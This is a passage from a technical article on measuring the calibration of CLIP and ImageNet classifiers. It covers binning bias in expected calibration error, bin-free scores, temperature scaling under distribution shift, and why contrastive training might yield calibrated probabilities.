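| ImageNet-A, 7,500 | 15 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.018 |

These figures are for single bins. A whole model's ECE averages over all its bins, many of which may have an accuracy near 1 and little noise. For example, two perfectly calibrated models could be tested on 40,000 ImageNet images with 100 bins. The first has an accuracy of 0.99 in 60 bins, 0.85 in 20 and 0.45 in 20, or 85 per cent overall. The second has an accuracy of 0.99 in 20 bins, 0.75 in 40 and 0.45 in 40, or 68 per cent overall, which is typical of a base-sized CLIP model. Although neither model has any calibration error, their expected ECEs are about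 0.009 and 0.016.

A reported ECE of 0.010, such as the smaller ViT's in the 2021 comparison, may therefore be little more than noise. Differences of half a point between models of unequal accuracy need correction before they can be interpreted. On ImageNet-A, with 100 bins, even differences of one or two points are doubtful.

Larger errors are much safer to interpret. If a bin's true gap is several times its standard error, noise raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average barely changes. The LAION-400M version of ViT-B/16 has an ECE of 7.3 per cent on ImageNet with 15 bins, which is too large for noise to explain.

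Noise could explain why CLIP lost its lead on ImageNet after histogram binning, when its ECE was 0.80 per cent and the classifiers' ECEs were 0.43 to 0.55 per cent. The method used ten bins, with 25,000 images for fitting and another 25,000 for testing. If the bins were of equal size, each corrected confidence was based on about 2,500 images and tested on about 2,500 others, so chance affected both the correction and the test. Even if each bin's underlying accuracy were the same in both halves, the two imaginary models would have expected ECEs of about 0.5 and 0.9 per cent. Those values are close to the published ones, so histogram binning probably removed CLIP's lead without showing that CLIP was worse calibrated.

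### Better ways to estimate calibration error

Researchers can subtract an estimate of the noise. For the squared version of ECE, the usual correction replaces each bin's squared gap with

$$(\bar{a}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{a}_b(1-\bar{a}_b)}{n_b - 1} ,$$

where $\bar{a}_b$ is the measured accuracy, $\bar{c}_b$ the mean confidence and $n_b$ the number of images. For the ordinary absolute version, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a correction that uses simulation to approximate the excess and then subtracts it. It also warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

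More data helps only if the number of bins doesn't grow too fast. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias of the squared version approaches zero as the number of images grows, provided the number of bins grows more slowly. For the absolute version, some bias remains without further assumptions.

No correction can make an estimate of calibration error right on average in every case. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that always gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability of one half. If the true probability is $\theta$, the model's calibration error is $|\theta - 1/2|$. The average value of any estimate from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$, but $|\theta - 1/2|$ has a sharp corner at one half, which no polynomial has, so the two can't be equal for every $\theta$, however large $n$ is.

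Their own method avoids counting noise as error by using separate data to decide the direction of the error. It fits a recalibration function on part of the test data, then uses that function to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on each remaining image. The method then averages confidence minus outcome for images with predicted overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence for images with predicted underconfidence. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to images it gets right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 0.1 when the predicted direction is correct and −0.1 when it is wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected result is zero either way. Wrong directions can only lower the estimate, so on average it cannot exceed the true error. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ECE cannot do.

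Berta and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of tabular data. They drew new labels from known probabilities so that they could calculate the true calibration error. Their results on yes-or-no tasks are the relevant ones for ECE on ImageNet, because in top-label calibration each prediction is simply right or wrong. On these tasks, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and testing overestimated the error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for versions of the new method.

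Ordinary ECE still did fairly well. With 15 equal-sized bins, it was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE in accuracy. Estimators that reused the data were better than V-ECE at ranking the eight models on each dataset. Comparing CLIP with ImageNet classifiers is also a ranking, so these results don't justify discarding published ECEs, though they do cast doubt on very small values. However, the tests did not include image models.

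Temperature scaling makes the number of bins more important because it removes much of the real error and leaves the noise. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) evaluated 117,702 networks, with 39,234 designs each trained on three datasets of small images. After scaling, the ECE doubled with 100 bins and was five times as high with 500. The rankings of models with 100 and 500 bins were barely correlated. On CIFAR-10, 500 bins leave only 16 test images in each, so much of the 500-bin ranking must be noise. Before scaling, the number of bins mattered less.

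Tao and colleagues recommend using several bin counts when reporting calibration after scaling. This would be particularly useful for checking the claim that CLIP is better calibrated after scaling. The difference between average ECEs of 0.05 and 0.15 in *An Empirical Study* is too large to be noise with 15 bins, but some of the smaller differences on ordinary ImageNet images could be noise.

### Scores without bins

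Like NLL, the Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Unlike NLL, it cannot become arbitrarily large because of one confident mistake.

The expected value of both scores equals a calibration error plus the uncertainty that would remain after the best possible recalibration of the model's outputs. This remaining uncertainty is usually smaller for more accurate models. The table shows three models on a two-class task, each of which assigns the same confidence to every image.

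| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.470 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.325 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is not, but B has the better Brier score and NLL because it is more accurate. Switching from ECE to either score can therefore reverse whether CLIP or an ImageNet classifier looks better calibrated. The switch usually favors the classifier on ImageNet itself, but it may favor CLIP on a test set such as ImageNet-R, where CLIP can be more accurate.

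To reduce the influence of accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted separate straight lines predicting NLL and Brier score from classification error across their models. They then compared each model's distance from these lines, where falling below a line means a better score than expected from the model's accuracy. The relationships between model families were much the same as with ECE, which makes it unlikely that binning produced the main results of the 2021 study.

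A straight line is still a rough correction because it depends on the models used to fit it, and a group of models at one end can pull it up or down. The remainder after subtracting it also includes differences in how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions, which isn't the same as calibration.

The drop in NLL after recalibration measures miscalibration more directly. Correcting model B's confidence to 0.90 lowers its NLL from 0.470 to 0.325, so miscalibration accounted for 0.145 of the original NLL. For model A, the drop is zero. Researchers can estimate the drop for CLIP and an ImageNet classifier by fitting a recalibration function on some images and measuring the change in NLL on others. Fitting only a single temperature would give a lower estimate, because it cannot correct every kind of miscalibration.

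Tao and colleagues found that NLL and the Brier score mostly agreed with ECE across their networks. But one version of ECE, which calculates the error separately for each class using bins of equal size, tended to rank models in the opposite order to the standard measures on their 120-class version of ImageNet. Most of the probabilities in those bins are for unlikely classes, so a good result may be weak evidence that the top prediction is well calibrated.

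### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Minderer and colleagues judged CLIP's calibration "given its accuracy", which requires comparing it with classifiers of similar accuracy, and there are few of these on ImageNet. The supervised and CLIP models that Vishniakov and colleagues matched by architecture differed in accuracy by 18 to 19 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is about 67 per cent accurate, while the classifiers that Pinto and colleagues tested ranged from 74 to 86 per cent.

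One way around the problem is to extend the trend among classifiers down to CLIP's accuracy, but the trend's direction can depend on the number of bins. If less accurate classifiers appear to have lower ECEs, CLIP needs a low ECE to match the extended trend, whereas if they appear to have higher ECEs, the same ECE for CLIP can look good. The number of bins can therefore affect the judgement even when CLIP's ECE hardly changes.

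Some larger CLIP models are close in accuracy to conventional classifiers. The large ConvNeXt and ViT CLIP models trained on LAION-2B are about 75 per cent accurate, with ECEs of 1.7 and 3.0 per cent. Pinto and colleagues report ECEs of 3.5 per cent for a BiT classifier with 74.0 per cent accuracy and 1.4 per cent for a ViT classifier with 78.0 per cent accuracy. Both CLIP ECEs fall between those of the two classifiers, so this rough comparison across studies shows no general advantage for either group.

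Models matched on ImageNet accuracy also differ in other ways. The classifier may be small or old, while the CLIP model is large and was trained on billions of image-text pairs.

Plotting error against ECE lets us compare models without choosing one accuracy level. Minderer and colleagues found that the set of models that no other model beat on both error and ECE rarely changed when they used other versions of ECE, even if the ranking by ECE alone did. On ImageNet, ImageNet classifiers are usually more accurate than CLIP models, but CLIP models are sometimes better calibrated. Changing the ECE bins doesn't affect accuracy, but it may change which model looks better calibrated.

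### The choice of classes and prompts

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Minderer and colleagues drop the logits for the other 800, and Tu and colleagues also drop the logits for absent classes. Dropping logits raises the remaining probabilities by different amounts for different models.

Suppose two models each give a sketch a top probability of 0.5, for a class on the list of 200. The first gives a total of 0.4 to classes not on the list, and the second gives them 0.1. After the restriction, the first model's confidence is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ and the second's is $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. Accuracy changes too, because a model can no longer predict a class that is absent from the test set. In principle, the restriction could reverse even a large difference in ECE.

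Restricting the task to 200 classes is closer to normal use for CLIP than for an ImageNet classifier. A CLIP user who expects 200 classes writes 200 prompts. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, and someone who deploys it on unfamiliar images may not know which 800 to ignore. Results for the restricted task show how each model performs when the user knows which classes to expect, but not how calibrated the original classifier is across all its outputs. Reporting ECE with and without the restriction would show how much it affects each model.

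Tu and colleagues found that CLIP had lower calibration error but also lower accuracy with one prompt than with 80, so using a single prompt can improve CLIP's ranking by ECE and worsen its ranking by accuracy. Choosing the best-calibrated prompts on the test images would give CLIP an unfair advantage, because the ImageNet classifiers have no comparable setting.

Part of the higher calibration error with 80 prompts may come from the way CLIP combines them. The usual method averages the text vectors for a class and then rescales the average to length 1. The average is shorter than 1 before rescaling because the vectors point in slightly different directions. If its length is 0.9 for every class, rescaling multiplies the average similarities by about 1.11, which is equivalent to raising the logit scale from 100 to 111. This raises confidence unless averaging also brings the class similarities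 closer together. A fitted temperature should remove this part of the error.

### When confidence is useful

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores don't help a person decide which images to check. For example, a model that is right on 70 per cent of images and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, but its scores are the same for right and wrong predictions.

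A second model has the same overall accuracy. On half the images its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy 0.90, and on the other half its confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy 0.50. Its ECE of 0.05 is worse than the first model's. But if a person checks the less confident half of the predictions, only 10 per cent of the rest are wrong, compared with 30 per cent for the first model. The first model would look better on ECE and accuracy together, although the second is much more useful for choosing which predictions to check.

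The cost comparison that Minderer and colleagues made for BiT models involves a similar use of confidence, since the user rejects the least confident predictions. If an error costs $\lambda$ times as much as a rejection, the average cost per image is

$$\lambda \times (\text{share accepted and wrong}) + (\text{share rejected}) .$$

They varied both $\lambda$ and the share rejected for eight pairs of models. When the two models differed in training length or came from different families, the more accurate one also had the lower cost in most practical cases. Between a ResNeXt-WSL model and a ViT-B/32, a 3-percentage-point advantage in accuracy outweighed an equal disadvantage in ECE. They did not report a comparison between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier.

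This set-up leaves little room for calibration to matter, because once the share of rejected images is fixed, only the order of the confidences determines which images the user rejects. Lowering every confidence by the same amount could change a model's ECE a great deal without changing the cost. The results show that accuracy and a good ordering matter more than ECE when a user can check a fixed number of images.

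Calibration matters more if the user bases decisions on the probability itself. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as sending an image to a person. The user should then send every image that the model has less than a 90 per cent chance of getting right. If a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to images it gets right only 80 per cent of the time, the user will accept them all, at twice the average cost of sending them to a person. A CLIP model with a high raw ECE could cause this kind of loss even if it ranks its predictions well.

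## What distribution shift does to overconfident and underconfident models

If a model starts out underconfident, its ECE can fall when the test images get harder, even though it makes more mistakes. Most shifts push models towards overconfidence, which at first offsets the underconfidence. An underconfident ImageNet classifier can therefore look robust to shift when it is not, and temperature scaling can worsen its calibration on shifted images.

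### How shift moves the confidence gap

On blurred or unfamiliar images, accuracy usually falls further than mean confidence, so the confidence gap rises. Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by 0.15, from 0.85 to 0.70, but lowers mean confidence by only 0.09. The gap then rises by 0.06. The table applies this shift to an underconfident model, an overconfident model, and the underconfident model after correction on ImageNet.

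| Model | Confidence on ImageNet | Gap on ImageNet | Confidence after shift | Gap after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Overconfident | 0.89 | +0.04 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Underconfident, corrected beforehand | 0.85 | 0 | 0.76 | +0.06 |

If ECE equals the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the underconfident model's ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.03, while the overconfident model's rises from 0.04 to 0.10. In both cases, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy by 0.06. The corrected model's ECE was zero on ImageNet but rises to 0.06 under the shift, twice what it would have been without the correction.

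Treating ECE as the absolute gap is a simplification, because some bins can be overconfident while others are underconfident. As a model goes from underconfidence to overconfidence, some bins will probably cross over before others, so its real ECE would fall to a minimum above zero. The example also assumes that the correction doesn't change how much the shift adds to the gap.

The underconfident model makes twice as many mistakes after the shift, and its low ECE depends on the shift's strength, so it has not become more reliable. A second shift of the same size would raise its gap to +0.03, and a third would raise it to +0.09. Users would need to know how strong the shift was before trusting the model's confidences.

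The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to correct a model. Let $u$ be the size of its underconfidence on ImageNet and $d$ the amount that the shift adds to the gap. Without a correction, the error after the shift is $|d - u|$. With one, it is $d$. The correction helps only if

$$d < \frac{u}{2} .$$

In the example, $u$ is 0.09 and $d$ is 0.06, so the correction increases the error because $d$ is more than half of $u$. A model that is initially overconfident by $o$ has an error of $o + d$ without a correction and $d$ with one. The correction therefore reduces the error by $o$ however strong the shift is, although the remaining error still grows with $d$.

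### Evidence from 2019 and 2021

Before 2025, studies usually found that calibration gets worse under shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images damaged in 16 ways at five strengths, for a total of 80 shifted test sets. They tested the network both on its own and with several methods for improving its probabilities. The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the damaged sets.

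| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One temperature, fitted on undamaged images | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ten networks averaged | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The temperature removed nearly half of the error at the lower quartile but only about a fifth at the upper one. The absolute reduction hardly changed (0.026, 0.030 and 0.035), as expected from the arithmetic for a model that starts out overconfident. The fraction fell because the shift added error that the temperature did not remove.

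Temperature scaling worsened calibration on another task from Ovadia and colleagues, predicting clicks on online adverts. They simulated shift by replacing some of the input categories at random, and scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. If the click model started out underconfident, that would explain the increase, but it is unclear whether it did.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues described how a model's underconfidence can offset the overconfidence caused by image damage. For each model, they found the temperature that gave the best calibration at each severity of damage. Most models were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so as the damage increased. The exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a convolutional family that was clearly underconfident on clean images and whose ECE fell on damaged ones. Minderer and colleagues called this improvement paradoxical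 and warned that such models are "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift". After they temperature-scaled every model on clean ImageNet images, calibration error rose with damage for all of them, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

They traced the underconfidence to label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their study trained with it. To test the explanation, they trained versions of EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how badly damaged the test images were. After scaling, the version with no smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had mostly lowered the confidences, which happened to improve calibration at some levels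 of damage.

The starting gap doesn't explain all of the differences under shift, however. In the 2021 study, ViT and MLP-Mixer lost calibration more slowly than the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but on heavily damaged images they were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling.

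### Newer classifiers that start out underconfident

Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that underconfidence was no longer an exception. They compared three newer ImageNet classifiers with three older ones.

| Model | Group | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | A larger ImageNet collection |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | The larger collection, first by filling in hidden parts of images |
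| EVA-S/14 | Newer | The larger collection, by filling in hidden parts of images |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | The larger collection |
| Swin-B | Older | None |
| ResNet-50 | Older | None |

All six models were then trained on ImageNet's labels. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, and 95 sets of corrupted images (19 kinds of corruption at five severities).

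On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but had higher calibration error. ConvNeXt was 86.2 per cent accurate and ViT 81.8 per cent, but before temperature scaling ConvNeXt's ECE was more than twice ViT's. In reliability diagrams, the newer models were underconfident and the older ones overconfident.

From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. On the damaged images, the newer models' ECE also fell as severity increased, while the older models' ECE rose. On ImageNet-A, where every model's accuracy dropped sharply, the older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same.

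Hekler and colleagues explain the fall in ECE as partial cancellation, as Minderer and colleagues had done for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. They also found that confidence rose relative to accuracy in every model but rose less in the newer ones, a difference that cancellation doesn't account for. So the newer models probably have some real robustness, but their falling ECE exaggerates it.

Temperature scaling improved calibration when images were mildly damaged but failed when the damage was severe. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is fairly mild. More flexible calibrators also failed at the two highest severity levels, so the simplicity of using a single temperature does not explain the failure. For ResNet and ViT, which started out overconfident, scaling still helped on both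 ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A. It hardly changed Swin's calibration anywhere.

ConvNeXt's results fit the rule about half the underconfidence if nearly all of its ECE of 0.094 on ImageNet was underconfidence. In that case, scaling should help as long as the shift adds less than about 0.047 to the gap. The newer models' ECE fell by at most 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, so scaling should have helped ConvNeXt there, and it did. EVA's worse result on the same images would also fit the rule if EVA was less underconfident to begin with.

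ConvNeXt's results on ImageNet-A are harder to explain. Hekler and colleagues report that ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift, yet temperature scaling increased its calibration error on ImageNet-A. Scaling should have helped an underconfident model if it raised confidence by the same amount everywhere, but a temperature changes some predictions much more than others, as two hypothetical predictions show.

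| Probabilities before scaling | Top probability at $T = 2/3$ | Top probability at $T = 3/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for one class, 0.05 for each of two others | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.40 for one class, 0.05 for each of twelve others | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Sharpening with $T = 2/3$ adds 7 points to the first prediction and 25 to the second. Most predictions on clean images resemble the first, but difficult images produce more predictions like the second. A temperature that adds 9 points on average on ImageNet could therefore add 20 or more on ImageNet-A and make an underconfident model substantially overconfident. Hekler and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would reconcile their two findings. Softening an overconfident model avoids this problem. In the table, it lowers the difficult prediction slightly more than the easy one, and overconfidence usually grows on difficult images.

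Even under severe shift, scaling the newer models was not always a mistake, and their ECE after scaling was still lower than that of the older models. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling. This is good advice for images like ImageNet's or slightly harder ones, but for much harder images, their results suggest leaving ConvNeXt's confidences uncorrected.

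Architecture alone can't explain which models are underconfident, because the supervised ViT-B/16 that Vishniakov and colleagues tested was slightly underconfident on ImageNet, while the one here was overconfident.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four kinds of medical image.

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
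| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four conditions |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because the signs of disease are often small, local patterns. The ultrasound result deserves less weight than the others because its 780 images were split between training and testing, leaving few to measure ECE.

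Hekler and colleagues then damaged the skin images in 15 ways, including some typical of clinics, such as black corners or writing on the picture. ECE rose along with classification error for every model. ConvNeXt and BEiT, architectures whose ECE had fallen on damaged ImageNet photographs, now behaved like the older models. The researchers conclude that the earlier pattern came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, not from architecture.

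A simpler possible explanation is that fine-tuning, which gave each network a new last layer and new confidences, may have removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of shift. Knowing whether each model was overconfident or underconfident on undamaged skin images would help decide between the two explanations. Either way, a model's behaviour under shift on ImageNet is a poor guide to its behaviour after fine-tuning on other data.

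### When a correction carries over exactly

A correction fitted on one set of images works equally well on another if each level of confidence means the same thing on both. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turn this into a precise condition for covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the model's prediction for image $x$ is right, and $\hat{p}(x)$ its confidence. For the top label, their condition is

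$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[r(X) \mid \hat{p}(X) = c\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[r(X) \mid \hat{p}(X) = c\bigr] \quad \text{for every confidence } c .$$

The source is the set used to fit the correction, and the target is the shifted set. Each side of the condition is the accuracy among images with confidence $c$. Dong and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. It is much weaker than requiring the two sets to contain similar images.

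Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to some clear photographs and some blurred ones, and gets 90 per cent of the clear ones and 70 per cent of the blurred ones right. If the two kinds are equally common, 80 per cent of these predictions are right and the model is calibrated at that confidence. In a shifted set where three quarters are blurred, only 75 per cent are right, and the model is overconfident by 5 points. A model that gave the clear photographs 0.9 and the blurred ones 0.7 would stay calibrated for any mix of the two.

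Meeting the condition does not make a model well calibrated. Dong and colleagues give an example with a single input $x$. The model's confidence in the first class is $1 - 0.25x^2$, while the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. Most values of $x$ are negative in the source and positive in the target. The model's confidence is 0.75 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, where the true probability is 0.5, so at that confidence it is overconfident by 25 points on both sets. The shift leaves its error unchanged, so a correction fitted on the source would work just as well on the target.

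The condition is only a guide for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, because researchers usually drop the logits of ImageNet classes that are absent from these datasets, so the way confidence is computed changes along with the mix of images.

### Why temperature scaling helps CLIP under shift

Hekler and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet can worsen calibration on shifted images, whereas Tu and colleagues found that it usually improves CLIP's calibration, even on ImageNet-A. Both findings can be true, because Hekler and colleagues tested no zero-shot CLIP models. A likely reason for the difference is whether the temperature softens or sharpens predictions. Softening an overconfident model's predictions also helps when shift adds more overconfidence, but sharpening an underconfident model's predictions makes that added overconfidence worse. This explanation is an inference from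 the arithmetic above, and neither study reports it.

Published reliability diagrams suggest that distribution shift makes some overconfident CLIP models more overconfident. The two base-sized models trained on LAION-400M that Vishniakov and colleagues tested were overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, and their ECE was about 6 percentage points higher on ImageNet-R. Confidence exceeded accuracy in nearly all the bins, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy must have grown by about the same amount. A temperature fitted on ImageNet would lower both models' confidence. If it lowered confidence by a similar amount on ImageNet-R, their ECE there would fall to about 6 per cent.

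OpenAI's models are a weaker test, because their ImageNet temperatures were presumably close to 1, so applying them would have changed the models' confidence little on any test set. The temperatures in Minderer and colleagues' 2021 study showed strong underconfidence only in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, so OpenAI's CLIP was at least not strongly underconfident.

The results for ImageNet classifiers also fit. In *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the classifiers' average ECE to 0.15. Softening an overconfident model's predictions should not raise its calibration error on images that make it even more overconfident. The rise suggests that many of the 24 classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet and that temperature scaling sharpened their predictions. The classifiers included ConvNeXts, which Hekler and colleagues found to be the clearest case of underconfidence.

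Shift usually raises the confidence gap, but not for every model and test set. The supervised models that Vishniakov and colleagues tested were slightly underconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, so sharpening their predictions might have helped on both. SigLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, and it may be slightly underconfident there. If so, a temperature that softens its predictions on ImageNet would worsen its calibration on ImageNet-R.

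The direction of the correction also doesn't explain the more important half of Tu and colleagues' result, which is how well calibrated each model is after scaling. It can explain why scaling lowers one model's ECE and raises another's. But doubling all of a classifier's logits would also double the fitted temperature, leaving the scaled probabilities unchanged. So if a model's original overconfidence or underconfidence comes only from the size of its logits, it has no effect on the scaled ECE. After scaling, the classifiers' average ECE was three times that of the image-text models, so shift must have moved the classifiers further from calibration.

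One possible reason is that the best temperature for CLIP changes little between datasets. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* proposes learning one temperature for each combination of CLIP architecture and pretraining dataset, then using it for every later task. It reports that the best temperatures for individual datasets and prompts were all close to the one learned on a large auxiliary dataset. This cannot hold for every task, because OpenAI's models need almost no correction on ImageNet but considerable correction on CIFAR-100.

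CLIP may also come closer to meeting the condition that Dong and colleagues derived. Its web training images include sketches and paintings as well as photographs, so a confidence of 0.8 may correspond to similar accuracy on all of them. An ImageNet classifier learns almost entirely from photographs, so its confidence in a sketch may poorly predict whether it is right. Researchers could test this by grouping ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch images by scaled confidence and comparing accuracy within each group, for both kinds of model. If web data is the reason, accuracy at a given confidence should differ less between photographs and sketches for CLIP than for the classifiers.

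## Can the effect of training data be separated from the training recipe?

CLIP may stay calibrated across photographs and sketches because its web training data included both, or because contrastive training produces better-calibrated probabilities from any set of image-text pairs. These explanations are hard to tell apart, but theory gives some idea of what the training method alone could contribute.

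### Why contrastive training might calibrate a classifier

Take an image $x$ and $N$ captions, one of which belongs to it. The true caption comes from the distribution of captions for that image, $p(t \mid x)$. The others come from unrelated pairs, so they follow the overall distribution of captions, $p(t)$. If every position is equally likely to hold the true caption, the probability that it is caption $i$ is proportional to

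$$p(t_i \mid x)\prod_{j \ne i} p(t_j) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x)}{p(t_i)} \prod_{j=1}^{N} p(t_j) .$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so it drops out. What remains is the ratio

$$r(x,t) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} = \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} ,$$

which compares how often the image and caption occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The probability that caption $i$ is the true one is therefore $r(x,t_i) / \sum_j r(x,t_j)$.

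CLIP's loss is the NLL of a softmax over its scores, and on average NLL is lowest when the softmax equals the true probabilities. The ideal score is therefore

$$f^*(x,t) = \log r(x,t) + c(x) .$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the image, so it raises every caption's score equally and cancels in the softmax. CLIP's training also includes picking the right image for each caption, which reduces $c(x)$ to a constant.

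Now replace the captions with class prompts $t_1, \dots, t_K$. Since $r(x,t)$ also equals $p(x \mid t)/p(x)$, the softmax gives

$$p_k(x) = \frac{r(x,t_k)}{\sum_j r(x,t_j)} = \frac{p(x \mid t_k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid t_j)} .$$

Suppose that images captioned $t_k$ have the same distribution as images of class $k$. If all classes are also equally common, then by Bayes' rule $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given the image. ImageNet's validation set meets the second condition because it has 50 images of each class. An ideal CLIP model would therefore be calibrated on it without having seen any ImageNet labels.

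The frequency of a caption on the web also cancels out, because $r$ divides by $p(t)$. A supervised classifier trained on unbalanced labels learns probabilities that reflect how often each class appears in the training data, so it favours common classes.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP and a supervised classifier with the same ResNet-50 on the same captioned ImageNet images. They gave the classifier normalised features and a learned temperature, so that it computed its scores much as CLIP does. The classifier's predictions still leaned more towards common classes than CLIP's did, even when CLIP's captions contained only class names.

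Wen and colleagues argue that CLIP is less biased towards common classes because a batch of 1,024 images contains only about 600 of the classes, so the model does not always have to choose between a rare class and the common ones. When they trained the classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias fell to about CLIP's level. They measured accuracy and the number of predictions per class, not calibration. But a model that favours common classes will tend to be overconfident when it predicts them, so this is some evidence that the recipe matters even when the images stay the same.

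### Where the argument breaks down

A prompt does not really stand for a whole class, because the titles of pictures often leave out the class name. For example, one ImageNet photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night" on Flickr, the photo-sharing site it came from. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images and found the class name in the titles of only 52 per cent, or 94 per cent when descriptions and tags were included. Pictures captioned "a photo of a payphone" are therefore a selected group, probably plainer than payphone pictures in general, and CLIP's ideal probabilities would describe that group.

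Classes are also rarely equally common outside benchmarks. If a user's collection has nine huskies for every wolf, and an image fits both prompts equally well, CLIP would give each class a probability of 0.5, but the right probabilities are 0.9 for husky and 0.1 for wolf.

Web captions often have nothing to do with their images, which changes the ideal score itself. If a share $\varepsilon$ of images carry a caption drawn at random, the ratio becomes

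$$r_{\text{noisy}}(x,t) = (1-\varepsilon)\, r(x,t) + \varepsilon ,$$

so even an absurd caption keeps a ratio of at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose that, with clean data, the right one of 1,000 classes has a ratio of 1,000 and each of the others 0.1.

| Share of random captions | Ideal confidence in the right class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 per cent | 0.87 |
| 30 per cent | 0.65 |

Random captions therefore make an ideal model underconfident at naming classes, and filtering them out raises its confidence. Filtering alone could make two models trained on data from the same websites differ in calibration.

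Real models also fall short of the ideal score. A ViT-B CLIP model has to represent $\log r$ as a multiple of the cosine between two 512-dimensional vectors, and it trains on a limited set of pairs. If it memorises them, it can lower its training loss by becoming more confident, as Guo and colleagues described for ImageNet classifiers.

Finally, CLIP learns its logit scale by matching captions to images, so the scale suits classification only if the model makes similar errors in both tasks.

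### How OpenAI's models differ from LAION's

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained many of the open CLIP models and published their settings in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022). They followed OpenAI's architectures and recipe closely, but several differences remain.

| | OpenAI's models | LAION models in the scaling study |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Private web collection | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
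| Filtering | OpenAI's own selection | Pairs that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rated as similar |
| Distinct pairs | 400 million | 80 million, 407 million or 2.3 billion |
| Pairs seen in training, with repeats | About 13 billion | 3, 13 or 34 billion |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 32,768 to 90,112 |
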